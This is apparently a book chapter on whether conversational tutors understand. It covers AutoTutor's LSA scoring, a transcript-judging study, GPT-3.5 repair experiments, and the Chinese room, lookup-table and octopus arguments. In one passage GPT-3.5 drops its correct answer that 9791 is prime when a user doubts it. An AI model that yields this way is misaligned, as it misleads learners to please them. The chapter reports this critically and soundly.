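A group at the University of Memphis developed AutoTutor in the late 1990s and early 2000s. It has taught introductory computing and Newtonian physics, among other subjects. In one physics problem, a boy in a freely falling lift holds his keys in front of his face and lets go, and the student has to explain what happens to the keys. Experts write a script for each problem. The script breaks an ideal answer down into the points a student should make, which the developers call *expectations*, and provides hints and other moves for each one. It also lists common misconceptions and their corrections. The student types her answers, and an animated figure speaks the replies.

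The program goes through the same cycle after every message from the student.

**Classifying the message.** The 2002 version of AutoTutor sorted the student's words into five types: assertions, questions with words such as "what" or "why", yes-or-no questions, stock expressions, and completions of a sentence that AutoTutor had left unfinished. The type determines which replies are suitable. For example, a student who asks for a definition should not get a comment on the quality of her answer.

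**Scoring the content.** If the message is an assertion, the program compares it with the expectations by *latent semantic analysis*, or LSA. LSA starts from a large collection of texts and a count of how often each word occurs in each passage. A mathematical procedure condenses these counts into a list of numbers for each word, called its vector, so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. In its simplest form, the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its words. The program measures how similar two sentences are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

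cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Real LSA vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If the student's sentence has the vector (2, 1, 0) and the expectation has (1, 1, 1), the top line is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 3. The lengths are √5 and √3, so the cosine is 3/√15, or about 0.77. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1.

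The developers set a threshold above which the student counts as having made the point. They have used values between 0.40 and 0.85. Our student has covered the expectation at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.85.

**Choosing a move.** If the score is too low, if-then rules select a move that might get the student to supply the missing words. In a problem about neck injuries in car accidents, one expectation is that the force of impact will cause the car to experience a large forward acceleration. A student who has typed all of this except the word "car" gets a *prompt*, which asks for a single word ("What experiences a large forward acceleration?"). A student who has left out more gets a *hint*, and one who has hardly begun gets a *pump*, such as "What else?" One version tried a hint, then a prompt, and then stated the point, going through this sequence up to twice. If the student's words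 match a misconception in the script, AutoTutor gives the correction. Once the student has covered all the expectations, it sums up and moves on to the next problem.

An obvious weakness of the scoring is that it ignores word order, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. "The earth pulls the runner" and "the runner pulls the earth" contain the same words, so they have the same vector and get the same score against any expectation. Confusing these two sentences might do no harm, since both are true by Newton's third law, but this kind of confusion would matter a lot in the lesson about the tied balls. The student reaches the contradiction by thinking that the light ball slows the heavy ball. LSA gives the same score to the claim that the heavy ball slows the light ball, which doesn't lead her to the contradiction.

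A similar problem turned up in a later version of AutoTutor for electronics. Researchers asked students to answer, wrongly, that you multiply the currents in the branches of a circuit to get the total current, when you should add them. All seven students whose sessions the researchers analysed used enough of the right words for the program to treat the answer as correct, and one of them began to doubt what he knew about electrical engineering.

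The developers did not claim that AutoTutor fully understood its students. In their tests, LSA scores correlated at about 0.5 with experts' judgements of how many expectations a student had covered, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They argued that tutoring can work with this much error because human tutors also have only an approximate idea of what a student knows. Students learned from AutoTutor in several trials. Experts had written the scripts that supplied the physics in its replies, and the program selected which part a student should hear and when.

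### Whether readers could tell AutoTutor from a human tutor

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge questions a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a computer. In *Human or Computer?*, Person and Graesser (2002) ran a variant in which the judges only read transcripts. They took 282 conversations between college students and the computing version of AutoTutor and cut each one off just before one of AutoTutor's moves. Six skilled human tutors then wrote what they would have said at that point.

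Each judge read 36 conversations. AutoTutor had produced the last move in 18 of them, and a human tutor had written it in the other 18. In the first study, 64 students rated whether a human or a computer had produced that move, from 1 (definitely a human) to 6 (definitely a computer). In the second, 24 students at another college did the same and also rated how appropriate the move was as conversation and how effective it was as teaching, with higher numbers being better on both of these scales.

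| Mean rating | AutoTutor's moves | Human tutors' moves |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, 64 students | 3.52 | 3.62 |
| Who wrote it, 24 students | 3.72 | 3.82 |
| Appropriate as conversation, 24 students | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Effective as teaching, 24 students | 3.76 | 3.81 |

The judges could not tell the human tutors' moves from AutoTutor's. In both studies they rated the human tutors' moves as very slightly more computer-like, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

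Person and Graesser point out two reasons for caution. The human tutors had just read a conversation in AutoTutor's style, and may have copied its short, scripted manner instead of writing what they would normally say. The study also had no condition in which the last move was picked at random from elsewhere. If judges could spot random moves but could not tell AutoTutor from the human tutors, that would be much better evidence that AutoTutor chose its moves well. This second point looks serious because the students in Garfinkel's experiment found random answers perfectly acceptable, and tutoring may leave similar room for almost any encouraging remark, since "Can you add to that?" fits after nearly every half-finished answer.

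The test also showed the judges only one move at a time. A human tutor who understands computers and a program that matches words might both reply to a vague answer with the same hint. Any difference in understanding would be more likely to appear several turns later, if the student misread the hint or challenged it.

Their ratings of teaching are not a reliable guide to quality either. They rated assertions, corrections, summaries and feedback as better teaching than pumps, prompts and hints. Assertions averaged 4.04 and hints 3.52. Person and Graesser note that this preference conflicts with research on how people learn, since the moves that students liked require the least thought from the learner. By the same standard, the judges might have rated Galileo's question lower than a plain statement of the law of fall.

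### Repair in conversations with GPT-3.5

Language models compose their replies instead of choosing them from a script, so they can respond to messages that nobody anticipated. Pütz and Esposito tested how well GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, handled misunderstandings. They looked at repair because a speaker who corrects a misunderstanding shows what she meant earlier, and a partner who has understood her should then be able to reinterpret those earlier words.

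In one conversation, the user wrote that he had dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke. "It" could refer to either object. The program did not ask which he meant, and expressed its regret about the violin. Pütz and Esposito then went back and tried out several versions of the user's next message:

- When he mentioned that he now had small pieces of glass everywhere, without correcting anything, the program switched to advice about a broken bottle. It did not mention that its last reply had been about a broken violin.
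- When he wrote that he had meant the bottle and not the violin, the program apologised and retold the accident correctly.
- When he wrote that "the other thing" broke and left pieces of glass, the program apologised again, but wrote that it sounded as if a bottle had been dropped. In the user's account it was the violin that he dropped.

The replies often repeated the user's wording, and small changes in his message produced different results. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the program could not grasp what the user was trying to repair, and that it got the accident right only by luck.

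This goes further than the transcripts justify. In the last version, the program correctly identified the bottle as what broke and was wrong only about what had fallen. That error shows that the program handled the scene unreliably, but it doesn't show that the correct replies were accidents, just as one mistake on a physics test doesn't show that a student guessed all her right answers. If understanding comes in degrees, the program may have had a little of it. The test is also a poor one because the word "glass" alone could have led the program to "bottle". Writing only that the other thing broke would have been more informative.

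The evidence that the program did not *ask* for clarification is clearer. In a second conversation, the user wrote that Mandy was taller than Bill and Bill taller than Charles, then asked how tall "Mandi" was. The program treated the two spellings as one person. Later in that conversation, he gave the same facts about "Zara" and asked about "Sara", and the program replied that it had no information about Sara. Both readings are reasonable, but a person might have checked which one the user meant. When the student answers that neither is faster because balls that are tied together land together, a tutor that does not check might guess which comparison she has in mind and carry on while she is thinking of another.

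The third conversation was about whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. The program replied that it was not, because 97 × 101 = 9797. The multiplication is correct, but 9797 is not the number the user asked about. When the user asked whether it was sure, the program apologised and said that 9791 was prime. When he asked again, it went back to its first answer and repeated the multiplication. Pütz and Esposito take this to suggest that the program had reached no conclusion of its own and changed its answer because the user seemed to doubt it.

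Pütz and Esposito add in a note that, as the conversation continued, the program returned to the correct answer and stuck to it. Further experiments suggested that users could not talk it into wrong answers on every topic, so it did not just agree with whatever the user seemed to want. Pütz and Esposito say that how such systems represent knowledge remains an open question. Still, their user knew that 9791 was prime and could tell when to stop asking. A student who types "Are you sure?" usually doesn't know the answer, and if her doubts can reverse a correct statement, she may leave the lesson with the wrong answer.

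These transcripts come from a few conversations with a model that is now several generations old. Pütz and Esposito chose them to illustrate a theory, not to measure how often each kind of failure occurred. A current model still has to work out any misunderstanding from the stored text of the conversation, but that doesn't prevent a better model from noticing that "it" is ambiguous and asking what the word refers to.

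This behaviour may well have changed since GPT-3.5. Newer systems that generate intermediate steps before they reply could test whether 9791 is prime by dividing it by the 25 primes below 100, and would then have a reason to keep to the result. Only testing a current tutor can show whether it asks for clarification when a student's answer is ambiguous and keeps to a correct statement when the student doubts it, because GPT-3.5's failures are no longer evidence either way.

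### From simple systems to language models

Garfinkel's random answers, ELIZA and AutoTutor show that something can take part usefully in a conversation without understanding what the conversation is about. AutoTutor is the strongest example because its students were trying to learn something and did. A language model's success as a tutor is therefore not enough on its own to show that the model understands.

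All three also depended on a narrow setting. The random answers worked only for yes-or-no questions, ELIZA needed a patient who expected to do most of the talking, and AutoTutor needed a problem for which experts had already written down the good answers and the likely bad ones. None of them could have answered Simplicio's objection about the added weight of the small stone unless someone had prepared for it. The random table would have produced a yes or a no, ELIZA perhaps a request to go on, and AutoTutor could have dealt with the objection only if the script's author had listed it as a misconception. A tutor built on a language model may well give Salviati's reply. Because that reply is in a famous book, giving it would not prove that the tutor understands it, but the simple systems could not have given it without a script.

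LSA adds up the words of a sentence and loses their order, while a language model's predictions depend on order. A language model can give the next word different probabilities after "the light ball slows" than after "the heavy ball slows". The reason for saying that AutoTutor could not tell the two claims apart therefore doesn't apply to language models. Calling both "just statistics" doesn't show that language models understand nothing, so a critic has to show that they fail for some other reason.

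Weizenbaum opened his article with the saying that to explain is to explain away. Once people see how a program works, he wrote, its magic crumbles and they think "I could have written that". This is a fair reaction to ELIZA, but having an explanation does not by itself count against a program. A complete account of how a physicist's brain produced her answer to Simplicio would not show that she had failed to understand him. ELIZA's explanation counts against it because it shows that the program would have replied just as readily if the user had typed nonsense in place of "hate". Nobody has written down the rules by which a language model answers a question about falling bodies, since training produced them, so further investigation is needed to find out whether they also operate without regard to the subject.

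Garfinkel's experiment applies to language models in one respect. People find sense in replies so readily that a student's feeling that an AI tutor understands her is poor evidence that it does. But the students in the experiment would presumably have found sense in the same answers if a real counsellor had carefully considered each one, so the ease with which people interpret a partner's replies isn't evidence against the partner's understanding either.

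## Arguments that good conversation does not prove understanding

ELIZA worked best on people who were not trying to catch it out. A judge who suspects her partner is a machine and can ask anything is much harder to convince, and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines against such a judge. Philosophers and linguists have since argued that even an excellent performance would not prove that a machine understands anything. Their best-known arguments are John Searle's Chinese room, Ned Block's lookup table, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus. The three have different premises and support different conclusions.

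### What Turing claimed for his test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. If the answer to the original question depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he argues, an opinion poll would have to settle it, which he calls absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

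Turing made fairly limited claims for the imitation game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes, but he did not offer this figure as a pass mark. He also admitted that a machine might lose because its thinking was so unlike a human's, so failure proves little. He thought this objection did not matter if a machine could play well. He never wrote that thinking consists in playing well, and he considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

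Turing comes closest to discussing understanding when he answers Professor Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing proposes an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether someone understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines examining a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thinks that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer call it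 an "easy contrivance", such as a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on.

The examiner's questions, like Simplicio's objection about the added weight of the small stone, require a reply that connects several things the opening move did not mention. But there are two ways to interpret success in Turing's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Turing Test* notes that people sometimes use the name for behaviour that supposedly guarantees a mind, because nothing without one could produce it. The philosopher James Moor, whom *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, treats the test as a source of evidence. If a machine passes a rigorous test, we have good reason to infer that it is intelligent, and we can withdraw the inference if it performs badly later. A single imaginary counterexample would refute the guarantee, but on Moor's reading it would show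 only that the evidence can mislead.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, which he calls "strong AI". Turing did not make this claim. Searle's example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say whether he did.

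Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by their shapes, and for passing certain symbols back out. He doesn't know that the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third some questions, or that the symbols he passes out are the answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to people outside, both sets of answers look equally good, although he understands only the English stories.

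The argument runs as follows:

1. A computer that runs a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, according to rules.
2. The man in the room carries out the same manipulations without understanding Chinese.
3. As far as understanding is concerned, the computer has nothing that the man lacks.
4. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding.

Searle says the program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, because the symbols do not stand for anything to the computer. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, as he understands English better than French and French better than German. But he says the computer, like his car, understands nothing.

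Searle's room can reasonably be called a computer, since Turing explained digital computers as machines that do what a person could do with a book of rules and a supply of paper. Searle's argument also holds up fairly well when nobody wrote the rules by hand, as with a language model. He considered a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons, and imagined the man in the room doing the same job with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to instructions. The man could also do a language model's arithmetic by following instructions. If the model has 100 billion weights and he does one multiplication per second, using each weight once, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word.

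### Replies to the Chinese room

Defenders of the systems reply reject the premise that the computer has nothing the man lacks. They agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

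This answer assumes that if a man does not understand something, no system within him does either. A defender can deny that. The man can correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, but when asked in English what the Chinese story was about, he has no idea. That is what one would expect if he contained two sets of abilities with almost no connection between them. Searle replies that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that describes how the Chinese symbols look to the man, and the dispute is about whether anything else in the system understands them. Searle's opponents can therefore fairly accuse him of begging the question, as he accuses them.

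Searle also argues that if a suitable program between input and output were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since at some level of description it also processes information. Someone who thinks such a program is enough can reply that the stomach does not answer questions correctly.

Our reaction to the story may also be unreliable. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block reports William Lycan's objection to one of Block's own examples, a robot run by an army of people. An observer the size of a molecule, standing in someone's sensory cortex, might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing about have anything to do with experience, yet the person is having experiences. Block thinks this illusion cannot arise when one person does all the work, as in Searle's room. That conclusion is hasty, because a man who takes thousands of years over one piece of text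 sees only a tiny step at a time, and is no better placed than the tiny observer to judge the whole. Block holds that some systems run by symbol-shuffling people would be intelligent, provided that their inner states affect one another as ours do.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot, where it receives signals from a television camera and moves the robot's arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. His first point is a good objection to strong AI as he defines it. The second, like his answer to the systems reply, assumes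 that the robot understands no more than the man inside it.

According to the other-minds reply, behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand, so we should also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves equally well. Turing had made a similar argument in answer to Jefferson. He wrote that someone who refuses to accept behaviour as a sign of thought will end up unsure whether anyone else thinks, and that we usually avoid this by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle replies that his question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. The objection therefore leaves his premises intact, because understanding could be more than behaviour even if behaviour is our only evidence for it.

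The student with an AI tutor does have to go by evidence, however, and Searle accepts that behaviour can count as evidence. If a robot behaved like a human being over a large range of situations, he says, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. Whether he would be right to do so depends on whether his argument against programs succeeds.

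Searle argues that simulating understanding no more produces understanding than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. But a program that simulates a person adding two numbers does produce their sum. Understanding of content seems closer to addition, since the Chinese room as Searle describes it can make inferences about restaurants, though awareness of meaning may be closer to rain. The man in the room most obviously lacks the experience of Chinese text as meaningful, so the thought experiment is more persuasive about awareness of meaning than about understanding of content.

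### Block's lookup table

Block argues against a definition of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. He first improves on Turing's test by removing the human judge, who might be fooled by a program like ELIZA or be prejudiced against a machine with an odd style. Under the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that fits this definition.

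A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keeps those in which everything one party says is sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

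Block argues in four steps:

1. If intelligence were the capacity to give sensible replies, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because it only looks up what its programmers wrote.
4. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

The obvious objection to the second step is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

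A more economical machine would store a branching tree with only one reply to each remark. Only the judge's choices then multiply. If she can choose among N remarks at every turn, a conversation with n turns requires N + N² + … + Nⁿ stored replies, which is roughly Nⁿ when N is large. With Block's figure of 10¹⁵ for N, the numbers are:

| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store | For comparison |
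|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ | |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

The student in the physics lesson typed three messages, so a table covering everything she might have typed would need 10⁴⁵ replies. Narrowing the subject makes the table manageable only for short conversations. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would still need 10³⁰ replies, and writing them at a billion per second would take more than 30 trillion years.

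Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He compares his opponent to someone whose definition of "life" implies that paper clips are alive. An absurd consequence refutes a definition, and if the definition is meant to tell us what intelligence *is*, that consequence can come from an imaginary case as well as a real one. He adds that the tapes might fit inside a head if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible. The argument doesn't need this, because a definition should hold in every case that we can coherently describe.

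Impossibility matters much more on Moor's reading, where conversation is evidence. Because nobody can build the table, a judge who has talked freely with a real machine for an hour can rule out that it was looking up whole conversations. It must have had a more efficient way of finding its replies. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought this was the task of intelligence: to avoid a search that grows exponentially. Block considers adding their condition to the definition and answers that this would concede his point, since it is a condition on inner processing. He is right, but the judge can still learn something about that processing from the machine's behaviour.

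Other critics object to the third step, saying that Block has merely redefined "intelligent" or that he is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He answers the first charge with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are really playing each other. Once we know this, we stop admiring his chess, without having changed the meaning of any word. Against the charge of prejudice, Block says he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, and that he excludes only processing as elementary as the table's.

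He also does not claim that the intelligence of every machine belongs to its programmers. If his table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would deserve the credit for its own puns. By the same reasoning, a teacher deserves the credit for the tutor's question about the tied balls if the question came from her notes, but the model deserves most of the credit if it worked the question out.

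Language models are not lookup tables of Block's kind. A network with 100 billion weights cannot store 10³⁰ replies, and it responds to messages that nobody has typed before. That doesn't show that its processing is of the right kind. Block says only that his machine lacks the necessary "richness", which may have to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more. He also suspects that a small table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well in Turing's game as most people, who get bored and misread sentences. A language model could be a very large collection of such tricks, or it could use general principles of mechanics. Block's argument doesn't settle which, but it is a reason to look inside the model, as researchers now do.

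### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) criticise claims that language models "understand" text. They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses an expression to do and concerns something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent. A listener understands "Open the window!" by working out from the words that the speaker wants the window opened.

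Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning connects form with something outside language.
2. A language model receives only form in training.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the connection.

They conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult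 and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, but the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

Bender and Koller connect this with the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. A person who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. At some point the learner has to connect a word to a thing.

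In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and denies that they show understanding. In the octopus argument, Bender and Koller predict that a system without meaning will eventually make a revealing mistake, so evidence can count against their view. They had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, complete the words "Three plus five equals". It never wrote "eight" in five attempts, and they thought the task was beyond any pure language model, but current chatbots do it easily.

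A defender of the octopus argument can reply that these chatbots are not pure language models. Their post-training adds people's ratings and checked answers, and many of the chatbots also receive pictures. Bender and Koller explicitly exempt systems that learn from such additional information, and allow that these might acquire some aspects of meaning. If so, the chatbots' success doesn't refute the argument, but we also can't use the argument to decide whether a current AI tutor has learned meaning.

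Bender and Koller's claim that text contains too little information is doubtful. They illustrate it with a model that has read all the Java code on a public website but never seen a program run, and ask how it could predict what a program will do. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests, which state what output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this as partial grounding, but say that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests. Ordinary text also contains similar material, such as worked sums, recipes with their results, and reports of what happened when someone dropped two balls. Training a network to predict text favours using whatever regularities this material contains.

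They also argue that, without meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Here they treat something like Block's table as the only alternative to meaning. A system could instead learn how ropes, levers and weights depend on one another, as far as text describes them, and apply this to a catapult it had never read about. It might still be unable to pick out a coconut, but A can do that herself. She needs a reply that gets the relations between the parts right.

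Bender and Koller cite Searle with approval, but they disagree with him about images. They expect a model to learn more of what words mean if it receives photographs along with text, while Searle holds that a camera only supplies more symbols. A critic of a tutor trained on text and pictures therefore has to choose between the two positions.

### Words that refer through a community

Many philosophers hold that a speaker can refer to a thing without any contact with it. According to *semantic externalism*, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Someone who has only come across the name can ask when Peano was born, and her question is about him because her use of the name traces back to him through other speakers. They argue that the key question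 for a language model is whether it belongs to a community that uses the name in this way. If it does, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, even if the model lacks grounding.

The octopus gets the word "coconut" from A and B, who have handled coconuts, so its use of the word may be connected to coconuts through them. This is an answer to the premise that form alone cannot connect a word with the world.

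*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* accepts externalism but rejects this use of it. The paper cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a speaker borrows a name's reference from others only if she has a *deferential intention*, an intention to use the name for whatever they use it for. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot borrow the reference of "Peano" from other people, however many have written about him.

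How damaging this is depends on what such an intention involves. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding version, which requires a speaker to think about her speech community and about reference, from a weaker one, which requires only an implicit sense of belonging to the community and conforming to its use. The demanding version would exclude small children, who refer to people and things long before they can discuss reference. It is harder to deny that a program meets the weaker version if it follows established usage and accepts correction, though a critic can say that it only behaves as if it intended to conform. As with quasi-assertion, one could then grant that the tutor only quasi-refers to falling balls, and ask what difference that makes to the student.

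Even if the externalists are right that an AI's words can refer to things, a speaker can refer to something without understanding much about it. Frankish's sentence about quarks refers to quarks, though he barely understands it. So the externalist reply gives us a reason to think that the tutor's sentences are about balls, but no reason to think that the tutor understands how balls fall.

### Meaning from the relations among words

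Another reply to Bender and Koller is to question the premise that meaning always lies in a connection with something outside language. On *conceptual-role* theories, such as Brandom's inferentialism, a word's meaning depends largely on its connections with other words. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose own argument rests on reference, say that a language model should in principle be able to learn such connections, particularly inferences, because it works with connections between words.

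Galileo's argument in the physics lesson depends mostly on these connections. For example, if one ball is heavier than another, the second is not heavier than the first. Two balls tied together weigh more than either alone. Nothing can fall both faster and slower than the same ball at the same time. A system that applied these connections correctly to new cases would have much of what the argument requires, even if it had never seen a ball. This reply is more relevant to understanding content than the externalist one.

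Connections among words do not fully determine what the words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. As Mandelkern and Linzen note, people on both planets make the same inferences with the word "water", yet they refer to different liquids. Similarly, a reader could learn from text that "left" and "right" are opposites and that most people write with the right hand, and still not know which side of a room is the left one.

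Bender and Koller would say that a model with only connections between words has learned a reflection of meaning, which is useful but incomplete. Someone who accepts a conceptual-role theory can agree and still count what the model has learned as part of the meaning. How much is missing depends on the subject. A text-only tutor may lack something important when teaching painting. It is hard to think of anything that looking at the world would add to a lesson on prime numbers.

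### Two conclusions that need different support

Showing that good conversation does not prove understanding does not show that a particular machine lacks it. Block's argument supports the first conclusion well, because it only requires readers to agree that his lookup table does not think. Searle's room also supports it, but only for readers who reject the systems reply. The octopus adds little here, since Bender and Koller expect its lack of understanding to show in conversation.

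Searle also argues for the second conclusion, and applies it to anything that is supposed to understand solely because it runs a program. That would include every language model, but his argument requires the disputed inference that the whole system does not understand because the man does not. Bender and Koller defend the second conclusion only for systems trained on form alone, and their argument depends on a definition of meaning that conceptual-role theorists reject. Block does not argue for it, and his own conclusion could be true even if a language model understood physics thoroughly.

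A critic who relies on Block therefore still has to show what is wrong with the processing inside the tutor. The tutor's defender can cite a good answer to Simplicio's objection as evidence of understanding. That evidence would be much weaker if someone found Salviati's reply in the course notes, and stronger if the tutor also answered objections that no one had written down.

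## What it is to understand a subject, and how models are tested for it

A tutor that can answer objections nobody has written down must have more than a stock of correct sentences about falling bodies. Philosophers who study knowledge similarly distinguish understanding a subject from knowing facts about it. Their account makes fairly clear what a test of understanding should measure. Some researchers have given language models several such tests, and others have looked for signs of understanding inside the networks.

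### Knowing facts and grasping how they connect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Understanding* (2021) explains that a person can know a fact in isolation, while understanding concerns how things are connected. Someone can know that it is raining just by looking, for example, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Even understanding why a coffee cup spilled requires connecting the spill with the knee that knocked the table. Many philosophers think the connections that matter are *dependence relations*, which determine how one thing would change if another did. Causal relations are the most familiar example.

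Suppose someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now seems to know why there are tides, but the philosopher Duncan Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull causes them. Stephen Grimm compares what she is looking for to a map of causes, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. He calls such maps "mobile" because a person who grasps one can work out how the rest would change if one value changed. A mechanic who understands engines can do this with an engine she has never seen.

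Alison Hills, a British philosopher, calls this ability cognitive control. In an article from 2016, she lists what it allows a person to do. Someone who understands why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, can usually:

- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain why *p* in her own words
- conclude that *p* when she learns that *q*
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the facts are slightly different
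- give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*
- find the right explanation in a similar case

Other philosophers doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that knowledge requires abilities too, since a driver knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed a different colour. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. A tester can use Hills's list without settling this dispute.

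### What the tutor would have to do

The question about the tied balls reveals a conflict in the student's assumptions, but it doesn't explain why the heavy ball falls no faster. Newton's mechanics explains that gravity pulls harder on the heavy ball, but the ball also needs proportionally more force to accelerate. If *m* is a ball's mass and *g* is the strength of gravity, the pull is *mg*. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it equals *mg/m*, which is *g* whatever the ball's mass.

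To satisfy Hills's list, the tutor must be able to use this explanation as well as state it. If the student asks, "So is the heavy one harder to get going?", the tutor should recognise that she has half the answer. It should also be able to explain the rest without the formula if she hasn't learned algebra.

New cases are a better test of understanding. Suppose two carts stand on a smooth, level track, one with twice the mass of the other, and someone pulls both with equal force. Unlike gravity, this force doesn't grow with the mass, so the heavier cart speeds up half as quickly. A tutor that had learned only that mass makes no difference to motion would get this wrong. Or suppose the light object tied to the heavy ball is a small open parachute. In air, the pair does fall more slowly than the ball alone. The tutor would have to accept this and explain why it doesn't show that a heavy ball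 falls faster than a light one in a vacuum.

A tutor might manage some of these tasks and not others, which fits the idea that understanding comes in degrees. One good answer is weak evidence of understanding, because physics books contain many problems about carts and parachutes, and the model may be repeating an answer it learned from them. A tester needs many cases, including some that the model is unlikely to have seen and some in which the familiar answer is wrong.

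### A scale for understanding algorithms

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose a scale that uses abilities of this kind and apply it to algorithms, step-by-step procedures for computing something. This partly avoids the dispute about whether a system can learn what coconuts are from text alone, because text can describe an algorithm completely.

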